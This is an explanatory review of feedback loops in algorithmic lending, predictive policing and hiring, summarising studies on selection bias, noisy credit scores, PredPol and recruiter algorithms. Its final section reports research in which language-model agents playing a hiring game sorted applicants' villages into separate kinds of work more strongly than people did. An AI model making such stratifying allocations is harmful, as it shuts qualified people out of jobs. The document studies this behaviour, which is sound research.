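The company was right to expect most of these people to default, unlike the refused applicants in neighborhood P, who would repay as often as anyone else. During the experiment, the company lost an average of 729 yuan (about $109) per loan, or 3.8 million yuan in total. Yet by the same estimate, its usual screening would have refused about a third of all applicants who repaid.

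### What the approved loans had failed to teach

Lu and colleagues then trained one model on the September loans that staff had approved, and another of the same type on two-thirds of the loans in the experiment. Both models predicted repayment for the remaining third.

With only conventional data, such as income, education and loan history, the version trained on approved loans explained 4% of the variation in the share of installments that borrowers repaid, and the version trained on unscreened loans explained 12%. Adding data on phone use, online shopping and social media raised these figures to 63% and 79%. Those last two figures are extraordinarily high for credit data, and other lenders are unlikely to match them.

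The researchers also let each version choose the best 45% of the test applicants who used a microblogging site. The table shows the profit on the 243 loans each version chose. The last column covers only borrowers on whom the versions' choices did not overlap.

| Loans used for training | Data on each applicant | Profit, in yuan | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by staff | Conventional | 70,000 | 57% |
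| Unscreened | Conventional | 92,800 | 50% |
| Approved by staff | Conventional, phone, shopping and social media | 106,300 | 41% |
| Unscreened | Conventional, phone, shopping and social media | 118,400 | 34% |

With conventional data, learning only from approved loans cost the company about a quarter of its potential profit. The model also put too much weight on owning a home, earning a good income and living in a prosperous city. The staff had favored applicants with these advantages, so the company's records contained few examples of people who repaid without them.

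Limited data about each applicant also contributed to the problem. Supplying the missing outcomes reduced the share of homeowners from 57% to 50%, while adding more data about each applicant, with outcomes still missing, reduced it to 41%. A lender that knows little about applicants will rely on crude signs of wealth even if it has seen everyone's outcome. The kind of extra data also matters. The journal article *Profit vs. Equality?* reports that smartphone data improved both profit and access to credit for disadvantaged applicants, but that online shopping data could reduce access.

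Timing may also explain some of the measured difference in performance. The approved loans dated from September, while the unscreened loans used for training came from the same three weeks as the test loans. If the economy or the mix of applicants changed that autumn, the model trained on the September loans would have done worse even with complete data.

*Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) probably describes the same experiment, since two of the researchers and most of the details match, although it counts 5,999 loans. It also reports a longer history, in which staff approved 44% of 311,200 applications over 33 months. Of the approved applicants, 22% owned a home, compared with 13% of those refused.

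The paper measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen one who defaults. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model trained only on approved loans scored 0.659. A version that also learned from refused applications, without knowing their outcomes, scored 0.706 and earned 9% more profit. When the researchers gave this version the outcomes of 1% of the test applicants, or about 60 people, its score rose to 0.721.

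Evidence from other lenders suggests that the benefit of correcting training data varies. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from a microlender that had approved a random sample of applicants. They found that guessing the outcomes of refused applicants improved the model only modestly. The lender's tests overstated the model's accuracy because they covered only approved borrowers. Correcting those tests was more useful, and could raise profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected test to decide how many people to approve.

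These experiments show that a model trained on a record of approved loans can misjudge the people missing from it. In the Chinese case, however, human staff had made the approvals, and the models were never retrained on their own decisions. Neither account of that experiment reports how the errors affected protected groups.

### Why a thin credit record is hard to escape

A refused applicant also loses the chance to build a credit history. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how the quality of these histories differs between groups in the United States. They combined credit reports for 50 million people with property records and marketing data, and estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses.

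To compare scores fairly, the researchers needed to know how risky refused mortgage applicants were. They checked whether these people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had some other credit on their reports, so this method covers far more people than a lender's own records.

A widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default less well for disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. To check whether a better model would help, Blattner and Nelson then built their own models from as many as 219 credit-report variables, trained separate versions for each group, and gave small groups more weight. These changes did little to close the gap.

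The credit score was less accurate for minority applicants, mainly because of their credit records. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Differences in the amount of credit history, the types of loan and past defaults accounted for about half of the gap in accuracy between groups.

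An inaccurate score can hurt an applicant even if it is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a mortgage lender, the lender estimates an applicant's creditworthiness by combining the score, s, with the average for the applicant's group, μ. If the score is the only other information, the estimate is

ws + (1 − w)μ, where w = h/(h + h₀).

Here h is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its errors), and h₀ is the corresponding measure of how closely people in the group cluster around their average. The lender gives less weight to a noisier score.

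Suppose the group average is 70 on some scale, the lender's cutoff is 80, and an applicant scores 90. If the score is three times as precise as the group average, its weight w is 0.75, the estimate is 85, and the lender approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the typical error in the score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. That divides the score's precision by 4.84 (2.2 squared), so w falls to 0.38. The estimate for a minority applicant who also scores 90 is then about 78, and the lender refuses the loan.

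Noise has the opposite effect in a group whose average is above the cutoff, because the lender will approve most people unless it has convincing evidence against them. In the estimated model, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants, compared with more than half of other applicants, so noise mostly reduced approvals of minority applicants. Making the score equally precise for both groups raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half the gap in approval rates. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because a more precise score also identified more people who were likely to default.

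Being refused a loan could then keep an applicant's credit score unreliable. For example, someone with two credit accounts applies for a loan, and the lender refuses because it can't tell whether she is a good risk. She gains no new account and no record of payments. When she applies again the next year, her score is as unreliable as before, while a neighbor who got a loan has 12 months of payments to show. Blattner and Nelson call this possibility "credit score hysteresis", after a term for effects that persist once their cause has gone. They raise it as an implication of their results but do not test it.

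The figures from the Chinese microlender are consistent with the idea. Staff there approved 37% of first applications and 49% of later ones, and they used repayment records to judge people who had borrowed before. But people who come back for another loan differ from those who don't, so the increase does not measure the value of having a record. To measure that value, researchers could compare how accurate credit scores are a few years later for people who were just above and just below a lender's cutoff. Delis and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study business owners' incomes.

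This loop could explain only part of the gap in accuracy. Differences in credit records account for only about half of it, and those differences include past defaults as well as thin files. Some of the rest may arise because low-income and minority workers have less stable earnings, which makes defaults harder to predict however long the record is. Nearly all the mortgage applicants also had other credit, so one refusal would seldom completely stop a record from growing.

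### Do mortgage lenders underestimate minority applicants?

One result in the same study counts against a simple version of the loop. The Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 US law, requires regulators to examine how well banks serve poorer areas. The exams come at fixed intervals, so their timing depends little on local demand for credit. Blattner and Nelson found that banks lent more in these areas in the months around an exam, presumably to people they would otherwise have refused.

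Defaults on the extra loans show how risky people just below the usual cutoff are. If an exam leads a bank to make 10 more loans and causes 3 more defaults, the default rate among the additional borrowers is 30%. The estimated rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which the researchers treat as roughly equal.

If banks had been underestimating minority applicants, as the lender does in neighborhood P, the additional minority borrowers should have defaulted less often than the other additional borrowers, but they did not. This is better evidence than a comparison of ordinary borrowers because it concerns people the banks would probably have turned away.

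However, the estimate is an average over many banks, and it covers only refinancing loans in lower-income areas. A bank that was far too pessimistic about one neighborhood would hardly change the average, especially if other banks were too optimistic elsewhere. The result makes it less likely that US mortgage lenders underestimated minority applicants in general, but it doesn't rule out underestimation in smaller pockets like P.

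### An audit that found lower profits on loans to Black borrowers

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public audit of an algorithmic lender. It uses data from a US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The data include every variable that the platform's model used, which outside researchers rarely get. The main analysis covers 79,251 three-year loans that the platform made in 2019.

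They used a profit-based test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 to each of two groups and charges everyone 20% interest. In one group, 10 borrowers default and pay nothing, so the lender gets back $108,000 and earns 8%. In the other group, only 5 default, so the lender gets back $114,000 and earns 14%. The lender has overcharged the safer group for its risk, since it could have charged that group about 13.7% and still earned 8%.

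The test compares profits instead of default rates because default rates can differ between groups even when the lender treats everyone alike. If a lender accepts anyone with a risk of default below 10%, one group's borrowers might mostly have a 2% risk and another's an 8% risk. Interest rates that accurately reflect risk should offset that difference, making both groups about equally profitable.

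Coots and colleagues measured profit by the annualized internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent.

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

On this measure, the platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, relative to others, and charged women too much. The researchers checked two other explanations. One was that a cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns on their loans. The other was that some groups might shop around more and accept only good offers, but the same pattern remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken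 the first offer.

The researchers trace the difference partly to errors in predicted risk. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute model on the same variables. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates support this conclusion, because among people who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

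Adding estimates of race and gender to the substitute model corrected these errors, although its AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. A US lender could not legally use the corrected model to make decisions, but doing so would have reduced approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and increased approvals of women by 1.5 points.

These results come from one platform, and the researchers had to infer race and gender from names and addresses. But they cite other research with similar findings, including a 2025 study by Bakker and colleagues in which credit scores underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. This evidence suggests that lending algorithms do not always overestimate the risk of minority borrowers.

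### Why the audit does not settle whether a loop exists

A profit-based test covers only granted loans, so the lender that refuses everyone in neighborhood P would pass it, because its borrowers in Q are equally profitable whether or not they belong to protected group G. Coots and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical lender that turns away some minority applicants at random and offers fair terms to the rest.

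Unequal profits do not prove that there is a loop, either. The platform lent to many women and saw how they repaid, so its overestimate of their risk may not come from seeing too few outcomes. The error could last even if the platform approved everybody, because a model that does not use gender, and cannot work it out from other variables, gives the same prediction to a man and a woman with identical records. If the woman is safer, a model retrained on another million loans will still predict the average risk for both.

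The error about Black borrowers is also hard to interpret. Further lending should correct an estimate that is too favorable, but only if the model can tell the groups apart. The repayment data cover loans from only one year, so they cannot show whether the error was shrinking. The researchers also had 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, but without repayment outcomes they could not check whether later versions of the model repeated the mistakes of 2019.

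The audit's finding that prices favor Black borrowers is compatible with the finding that scores based on noisy credit records make minority applicants harder to approve. Suppose two people have the same short credit record, and one belongs to a group that defaults more often on average. That person's true risk is probably somewhat higher, because the record leaves out a lot, but a model that ignores group membership gives both people the same score. Its scores will be too favorable to the higher-risk group on average, yet too low for many members of that group who are very likely to repay. Blattner and Nelson show in simulations that noise alone can make a score appear biased in this way.

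A good audit would examine both the average error for each group and how well the model distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones within each group. Either measure could reveal a feedback loop only if researchers tracked it over time.

### What a retrained model might copy

A lender can also train a model to imitate past decisions instead of predicting repayment, as the established bank in the earlier example did. No labels are missing in that case, because the label is the lender's decision, which is recorded even for refused applicants.

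Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, took about 2.07 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and added artificial bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to the lenders' decisions. A model trained on the altered decisions reproduced the bias even though it did not use ethnicity, because the real applications contained enough other information to single out many of these applicants.

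This is inherited bias, and Tenev tested only one round of training. If a lender used the model and then trained its successor on the model's decisions, the successor could learn the bias in the same way, and the data would contain fewer human decisions to dilute it. A second round would be fairly easy to run with these data and would show whether the bias grows, fades or stays the same, but only for bias that a researcher had added.

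Evidence on learning over time comes from people rather than algorithms. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied loan officers at a microlender, using data on customers who applied more than once. The officers favored women, partly out of preference and partly because of what they believed about women's creditworthiness. The bias that came from beliefs diminished over time, which would make sense if the officers learned from repayment records. They would lack those records for any group they mostly refused.

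### What a lender would have to publish

A lender could make the loop measurable without revealing its formula or identifying any borrower. It would have to keep the following records for each version of its model and publish totals for each group:

| What to publish | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| All applications, with the predicted risk, the decision and the terms offered | To see whom each version refused and what it expected of them |
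| The dates of each version and the loans used to train it | To tell whether the model had learned from its own earlier decisions |
| Predictions by old and new versions for the same set of applicants | To separate changes in the model from changes in who applied |
| Repayment on a random sample of people below the cutoff, on ordinary terms | To see whether the lender was wrong to refuse them |
| Cases in which staff overrode the model | To account for refusals that the model did not cause |

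The random sample is the expensive part and the most important. To estimate a repayment rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a lender would need to approve about 250 people at random from each group for each version of the model. A lender that could not afford this could instead check how refused applicants repaid their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. This would cost much less but would miss people with no other credit, who are the most likely to be stuck with a thin credit record.

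Kozodoi and colleagues explain that researchers can often correct for missing outcomes if they know exactly how a lender chose whom to approve, even when its models have changed over the years. The correction becomes much harder if staff also overrode the models and refused people for reasons not recorded in the data, such as a court judgment, and these overrides are easy to overlook.

Another obstacle is linking borrowers' race to whether they repaid. US mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race and ethnicity, but the public mortgage data do not show who repaid. Lenders that make other consumer loans know who repaid but are generally not allowed to ask about race, so they would have to estimate it.

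A microlender could produce results soonest. The loans in the Chinese experiment typically ran for three to eight months, so a company that retrained its model twice a year could follow four versions in about three years. A lender that makes three-year loans would need at least twice as long to see how all the loans turned out. In either case, researchers would compare predicted and actual repayment among randomly approved applicants from each group. If a model trained only on ordinary approvals kept underestimating the same group's repayment, while a copy retrained with the random sample did not, researchers would have observed the feedback loop.

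## What have hiring and policing shown?

Feedback loops in policing differ from those in lending because officers add to the crime record wherever they patrol. If they catch someone carrying drugs, the arrest makes that district look worse in the data, while the same offense in a district without patrols goes unrecorded. The loop can therefore harm the places the system chooses, whereas in lending it harms the people the system refuses. Hiring is closer to lending, since a firm learns how well applicants interview only if it invites them.

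### Drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. The designers of PredPol, the best-known product of the 2010s, took their method from earthquake prediction, according to a column from the American Mathematical Society. One shock makes others nearby more likely, and PredPol assumes the same about crime. It calculates the expected rate of crime in a place at time t as

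λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the place's usual rate and tᵢ is the time of each earlier recorded crime. Each of those crimes raises the forecast by an amount that fades at speed ω, and θ is the number of further crimes the model expects it to trigger. The formula contains nothing about residents. PredPol said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", The Markup (2021) reported. But location can be a close proxy for race, and the formula treats an extra record the same way whether more crime happened or more officers were looking.

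Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They gave it police records from 2010 and had it predict crime in 2011 (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, including some that police were already concentrating on.

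That result showed inherited bias, and Lum and Isaac then simulated a loop. They supposed that officers found additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm recommended those places more and more. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the nonprofit behind the study, points out that this second result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. Even if the records had been representative at the start, using the algorithm would have made them unrepresentative. The result does, however, depend on the assumption that extra patrols produce extra records. No police force acted on these predictions, so the study shows only what the algorithm could do.

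### How nearly equal districts drift apart

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced this loop to an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B:

1. The urn starts with red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back.
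3. If the officer finds a crime, a ball of the same color goes into the urn. If not, nothing changes.

Suppose the two districts have exactly the same crime rate and the urn starts with ten balls of each color. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random value, not necessarily 50%, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls. There is a 37% chance that one district ends up with more than 60% of the patrols. More records do not correct an uneven split, because each new ball changes the mix less than the one before.

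Now suppose that a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Starting from an even split, 1,000 days of visits would uncover about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. B then gets slightly more visits, which uncover still more crimes there. B's expected share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the balls already in the urn. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

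That proof is about the very long run. With ten balls of each color at the start and one visit a day, B would have about 62% of the patrols after a century, and it would take billions of years to reach 90%. Over any period a police department might care about, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime.

The process is much faster if the system discards old records, as real ones often do. In the simulations by Ensign and colleagues, each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing every round. At that rate, the urn in the example would hold only about ten balls at a time, and one color would probably vanish within a few years. No officer would visit that color's district again, and by chance it could be the one with more crime.

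The researchers also ran the urn model with data from the two parts of Oakland that had the most recorded drug crime. They estimated that one had 57% of the crime and the other 43%. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first area.

### What residents' reports change

Police also record crimes that residents report, and these reports can arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. The table shows where patrols end up under the paper's formulas if residents in both districts report crime in proportion to its true rate.

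| Share belonging to the district with more crime | 10% and 11% example | Two parts of Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 52% | 57% |
| Patrols, using only crimes that officers find | 100% | 100% |
| Patrols, giving equal weight to officers' finds and residents' reports | 54% | 60% |
| Patrols, using only officers' finds, with the correction below | 52% | 57% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the runaway effect but do not remove it. In these two cases, the remaining error is only two or three percentage points. The assumption about reporting is a bigger concern, because residents of some areas report crime more readily than others. Reports also help little with offenses such as drug possession, which seldom have a victim to call the police.

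The proposed correction changes the third step of the urn. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the new ball goes in only if the second ball is the other color. Suppose B currently gets 90% of patrols. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds 99 crimes in 900 visits to B and 10 crimes in 100 visits to A. The rule keeps about 10% of the finds from B, or 9.9, and 90% of those from A, or 9. The ratio of finds kept from B to those kept from A is 11 to 10, which matches the ratio of the true crime rates.

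This wastes most of the data. The researchers also describe an alternative that keeps every find but gives it less weight the more often officers visit. Dividing 99 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1 gives 110 and 100, the same ratio. A police department could apply either method to the records it feeds into PredPol without changing the software. When Ensign and colleagues tried this in simulations of PredPol, its forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right values.

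Neither method works if officers never visit A, and neither corrects for how officers behave once they arrive. If officers search twice as many people per visit in B, the corrected records will still overstate crime there.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, which the department encouraged them to patrol in their spare time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a crime analyst chose them on the other days. The officers did not know which. The algorithm used the same kind of formula that Lum and Isaac tested, but its data were reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

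Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day.

| | Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino share of arrests in the whole division | Foothill | 80% | 80% |
| | North Hollywood | 72% | 72% |
| | Southwest | 96% | 97% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | Foothill | 33 | 61 |
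| | North Hollywood | 34 | 57 |
| | Southwest | 102 | 208 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes | Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| | North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| | Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(The shares leave out the few arrests of people from other groups, and the North Hollywood counts allow for its smaller number of algorithm days.)

The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the days with and without the algorithm, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes when the algorithm chose the locations. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's better forecasts, since its boxes also had about twice as much crime. Even so, police arrested 294 Black and Latino people inside the boxes on days with the algorithm, compared with 149 on days without it.

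The figures for whole divisions are weaker evidence than they look. Even on algorithm days, only about 6% of arrests took place inside the boxes, so the maps could hardly have changed the overall mix of arrests. The comparison inside the boxes is more relevant, but it is based on fewer than 500 arrests.

The trial tested only whether an algorithm's map leads to a different mix of arrests that day than an analyst's map. Both maps directed the same officers, so the trial can't show whether their arrests were already biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

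The trial also could not detect a feedback loop that builds over time. The department switched between algorithm and analyst daily, but all crimes went into one shared record. If patrols on algorithm days had distorted that record, both the algorithm and the analyst would have used the distorted version the next day, and the difference between their maps might not have changed. To measure such a loop, a department would have to assign whole districts to one method for months and keep their records separate.

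The trial does not contradict the Oakland simulation. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts themselves, so the algorithm's data depended much less on where officers went. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or offenses that police have more discretion to pursue. Brantingham and Mohler disclose in the published version that they co-founded PredPol and were among its directors.

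### What happened to predictive policing

In a 2014 survey of US police departments, 38% said they already used predictive policing and 70% expected to adopt it within two to five years, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. But near San Francisco, Oakland turned down predictive policing software, and Richmond and Milpitas ended their contracts with PredPol. Some officials doubted that predicting a crime would help them prevent it.

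The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. Its maker changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired parts of the business. The Markup noted in 2021 that few independent researchers had been able to study such products in use, because the companies did not publish their raw data. The main evidence for a runaway loop in policing is therefore still theory and simulation from the 2010s.

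### A hiring algorithm that values uncertainty

Research on hiring has come closer to testing a feedback loop with real decisions. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in data science, finance and business analysis. After reading the résumés, recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, yet only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

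The researchers trained their models on the 2,617 people whom the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The models learned to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer after an interview. Li and colleagues then had each model choose applicants from January 2018 to April 2019, selecting as many as the recruiters actually had. They compared three approaches:

- The static model learned once and never changed.
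- The updating model made its choices in rounds of 100 applicants and retrained after each round on the results.
- The bonus algorithm also retrained, but it added points for applicants whose prospects were uncertain.

The bonus algorithm scores each applicant as their predicted chance of being hired plus 1.96 × B, where B is larger for people who differ from those already in the training data. This score is an upper confidence bound, and the hiring subsidy that Komiyama and Noda proposed is based on the same idea.

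In a simplified version with a single trait, suppose 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had studied physics. A new physics graduate would get a bonus of about 0.27, and anyone else about 0.01. If both had a predicted chance of 0.10, the physics graduate would score 0.37 and the other applicant 0.11. After the company had interviewed another 200 physics graduates, the bonus for physics graduates would fall to 0.11. The predictions would then matter more, and if physics graduates had done badly in interviews, the algorithm would choose fewer of them.

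The static model appears in drafts from 2020 and 2021 but not in the main analysis of the final version. The table includes all three sets of estimates because they changed considerably as the researchers revised their models and methods.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Hired, 2020 draft | Hired, 2021 draft | Hired, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
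| Static model | 2% (2021 draft) | 15% | 24% | – |
| Updating model | 4% | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| Bonus algorithm | 24% | 25% | 33% | 27% |

In every version, the bonus algorithm chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and the estimates suggest that the company would have hired a larger share of the algorithm's choices than of the recruiters'. The recruiters needed 2,275 interviews to make about 230 hires. At the final rates, the bonus algorithm would have needed about 850 and the updating model about 720, so exploration would have required only about 130 more interviews.

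The algorithm had data on applicants' race, ethnicity and gender, so it could give a bonus to applicants from groups with few past interviewees, even though it was not programmed to favor diversity. When Li and colleagues removed those data, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the share among those the recruiters selected.

### Did learning from its own choices make the model worse?

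In the 2021 draft, Black and Hispanic applicants made up 5% of those chosen by the updating model, which retrained on its own choices, and 2% of those chosen by the static model. Both shares were low because of what the models had learned from the recruiters' past interviews. This evidence suggests that most of the problem came from those interviews and that retraining reduced it slightly.

The bonus algorithm and the updating model started with the same predictions, so at first their choices differed only because of the bonus. Li and colleagues saw no clear sign that either learned much over the 16 months. The experiment therefore shows that exploration changes who gets an interview, but not that it corrected mistaken predictions about Black or Hispanic applicants.

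The study also could not reproduce the full feedback loop. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that selects 50 theater majors when the recruiters interviewed only 5 of them. The algorithm could learn only from those 5, but a company using it would have interviewed all 50.

A simulation came closer. The researchers altered the data so that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The bonus algorithm detected this quickly, but the updating model took much longer because it had been selecting so few Black applicants. In Komiyama and Noda's theory, an underestimated group can stay excluded forever. The updating model did recover, but the researchers had made the improvement so extreme that even a few interviews would reveal it.

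### How far to trust the estimated hires

Because recruiters had never interviewed many of the algorithms' choices, Li and colleagues assessed the quality of those choices in three ways.

They began with the people the company did interview, whose outcomes they knew. They ranked these people twice, once with the bonus algorithm and once with a model trained to imitate the recruiters' choices, and compared the top half of each ranking. Of the people whom only the bonus algorithm placed in the top half, 17% got jobs, compared with 6% of those whom only the recruiter model placed there. This is solid evidence that the algorithm judged interviewees better, but it doesn't cover the 95% of applicants whom recruiters had rejected.

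To include them, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees who resembled the rejected applicants. Suppose the algorithm picks 100 people with similar résumés, of whom recruiters interviewed five and the company hired one. Each interviewee then stands for 20 people, and the estimated hire rate is 20%. One more hire would raise it to 40%, so a few unusual cases can change the result a lot. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, produced the 27% and 32% in the table.

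The weighting is valid only if recruiters did not pick those five for some strength missing from the data. This assumption is more plausible here than in most settings, because recruiters saw only the online applications. However, they did see some details that the models lacked, such as the exact university an applicant attended.

The third method tests for such hidden knowledge. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more generous than others. If recruiters could spot hidden strengths, the strict ones should have chosen better people, but the company hired their picks no more often than the generous recruiters' picks.

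Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a generous recruiter. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of those the bonus algorithm scored highly and 6.3% of those it scored low, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. The evidence is clearer on which applicants the updating model favored. Only 4% of the borderline applicants it scored highly were Black or Hispanic, compared with 14% of those it scored low.

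It is fairly certain that the updating model would have reduced the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees, because establishing this requires no information about missing outcomes. Both algorithms would probably have chosen better than the recruiters. The exact hire rates and the small difference between the two algorithms are much less certain.

All three methods also treat a hire as proof of quality. If interviewers were biased against a group, a model trained on their decisions would learn that bias, and more interviews would not remove it. The researchers could not train a model on performance ratings instead because they had ratings for too few employees.

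### What each setting lets a researcher see

| | Lending | Policing | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an outcome enters the data | After the lender grants a loan | When an officer finds a crime or someone reports one | After the company interviews an applicant |
| Whose behavior determines it | The borrower's | Often the officer's as well as the offender's | The interviewers' and the applicant's |
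| How long it takes | Months or years | Often less than a day | Weeks or months |
| Evidence about cases the system passed over | Refused applicants' other debts | Victims' reports and surveys of drug use | Random differences between strict and generous recruiters |

A police department could observe many rounds of a feedback loop in one year, while a lender might see only one or two. But policing outcomes are the hardest to interpret, because an arrest depends on what an officer chose to look for. Loan repayment is a much better measure, although the interest rate can affect it.

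Companies sometimes assign applicants to recruiters at random, which gives researchers a natural experiment. But hiring data lack an independent measure of who would have done the job well. Researchers who use language models as recruiters avoid this problem by inventing candidates whose chances of success are known. With real applicants, a company could check whether the people it rejected later succeeded in similar jobs elsewhere.

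## Do language-model agents develop bias from their own experience?

Wu and colleagues had language models play a hiring game in which every candidate had the same 90% chance of doing well in every job. The models still sorted the groups into separate kinds of work, and did so more strongly than people who had played the same game.

### How the game works

A language model plays a hiring consultant in an invented town, Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one job opens up and one person from each village applies. The model is told only which village each applicant comes from. It recommends one of them, is told only whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. The results of earlier rounds stay in the conversation, so the model can use them in later choices.

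The 20 occupations fall into four types, according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Lawyers and bankers belong to one type, doctors and teachers to another, receptionists and childcare aides to a third, and janitors and dishwashers to the fourth.

Suppose the first opening is for a lawyer, and the model happens to recommend a Tufa applicant, who does well. When a bank then needs someone, the model has only that one relevant success to draw on, so it picks another Tufa, who will probably succeed too. Jobs of this type come up about ten times in a game. After a few of them, the Tufa have a good record and the other villages have none. One failure changes little, since eight successes out of nine still look better than an empty record. This pattern hurts people from the other villages who wanted to be lawyers or bankers, without hurting the model's results.

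Wu and colleagues' measure of uneven spread, the stratification index, is 2 minus the average entropy of the four villages. A village's entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of its hires that went to each type of job. Entropy is highest, at 2, when hires are spread evenly across the job types.

| Who chose | Stratification index | A mix of jobs that gives this score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 50% of one type, 25% of another, 12.5% of each of the others |
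| People | 0.84 | 70% of one type, 20% of another, 10% of a third |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 | 85% of one type, 15% of another |

The human players were 200 participants from the earlier hiring experiment by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske. The seven leading models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The index measures which kinds of jobs each village gets, not how many. If each village ended up with its own type of job, all four would have about ten hires each, but one village would supply the lawyers and another the janitors.

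Outside this game, models sorted people about as strongly when they placed refugees in Canadian cities or assigned conscripts to military branches. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash made their choices through a software tool, as many agents do, they scored 1.11 and 1.42, respectively.

### Newer and larger models sorted more

Wu and colleagues compared two or three models from each of six families, such as GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with the 72-billion one. The newer and larger models generally sorted the villages more. But newer models tend to do better on standard bias tests, which consist of single, unconnected questions. A developer who relied on those tests could therefore conclude that a model had become fairer when its behavior over many decisions had become worse.

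The researchers suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results. A weak model may spread the jobs evenly because it makes little use of its record and chooses almost at random. A stronger one uses the fact that a Tufa did well as a lawyer to guide later assignments.

With so few versions in each family, it is hard to say whether age or size matters more. The Claude comparison, for example, is between an older, small model and a newer, larger one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not have continued.

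### What the invented villages rule out

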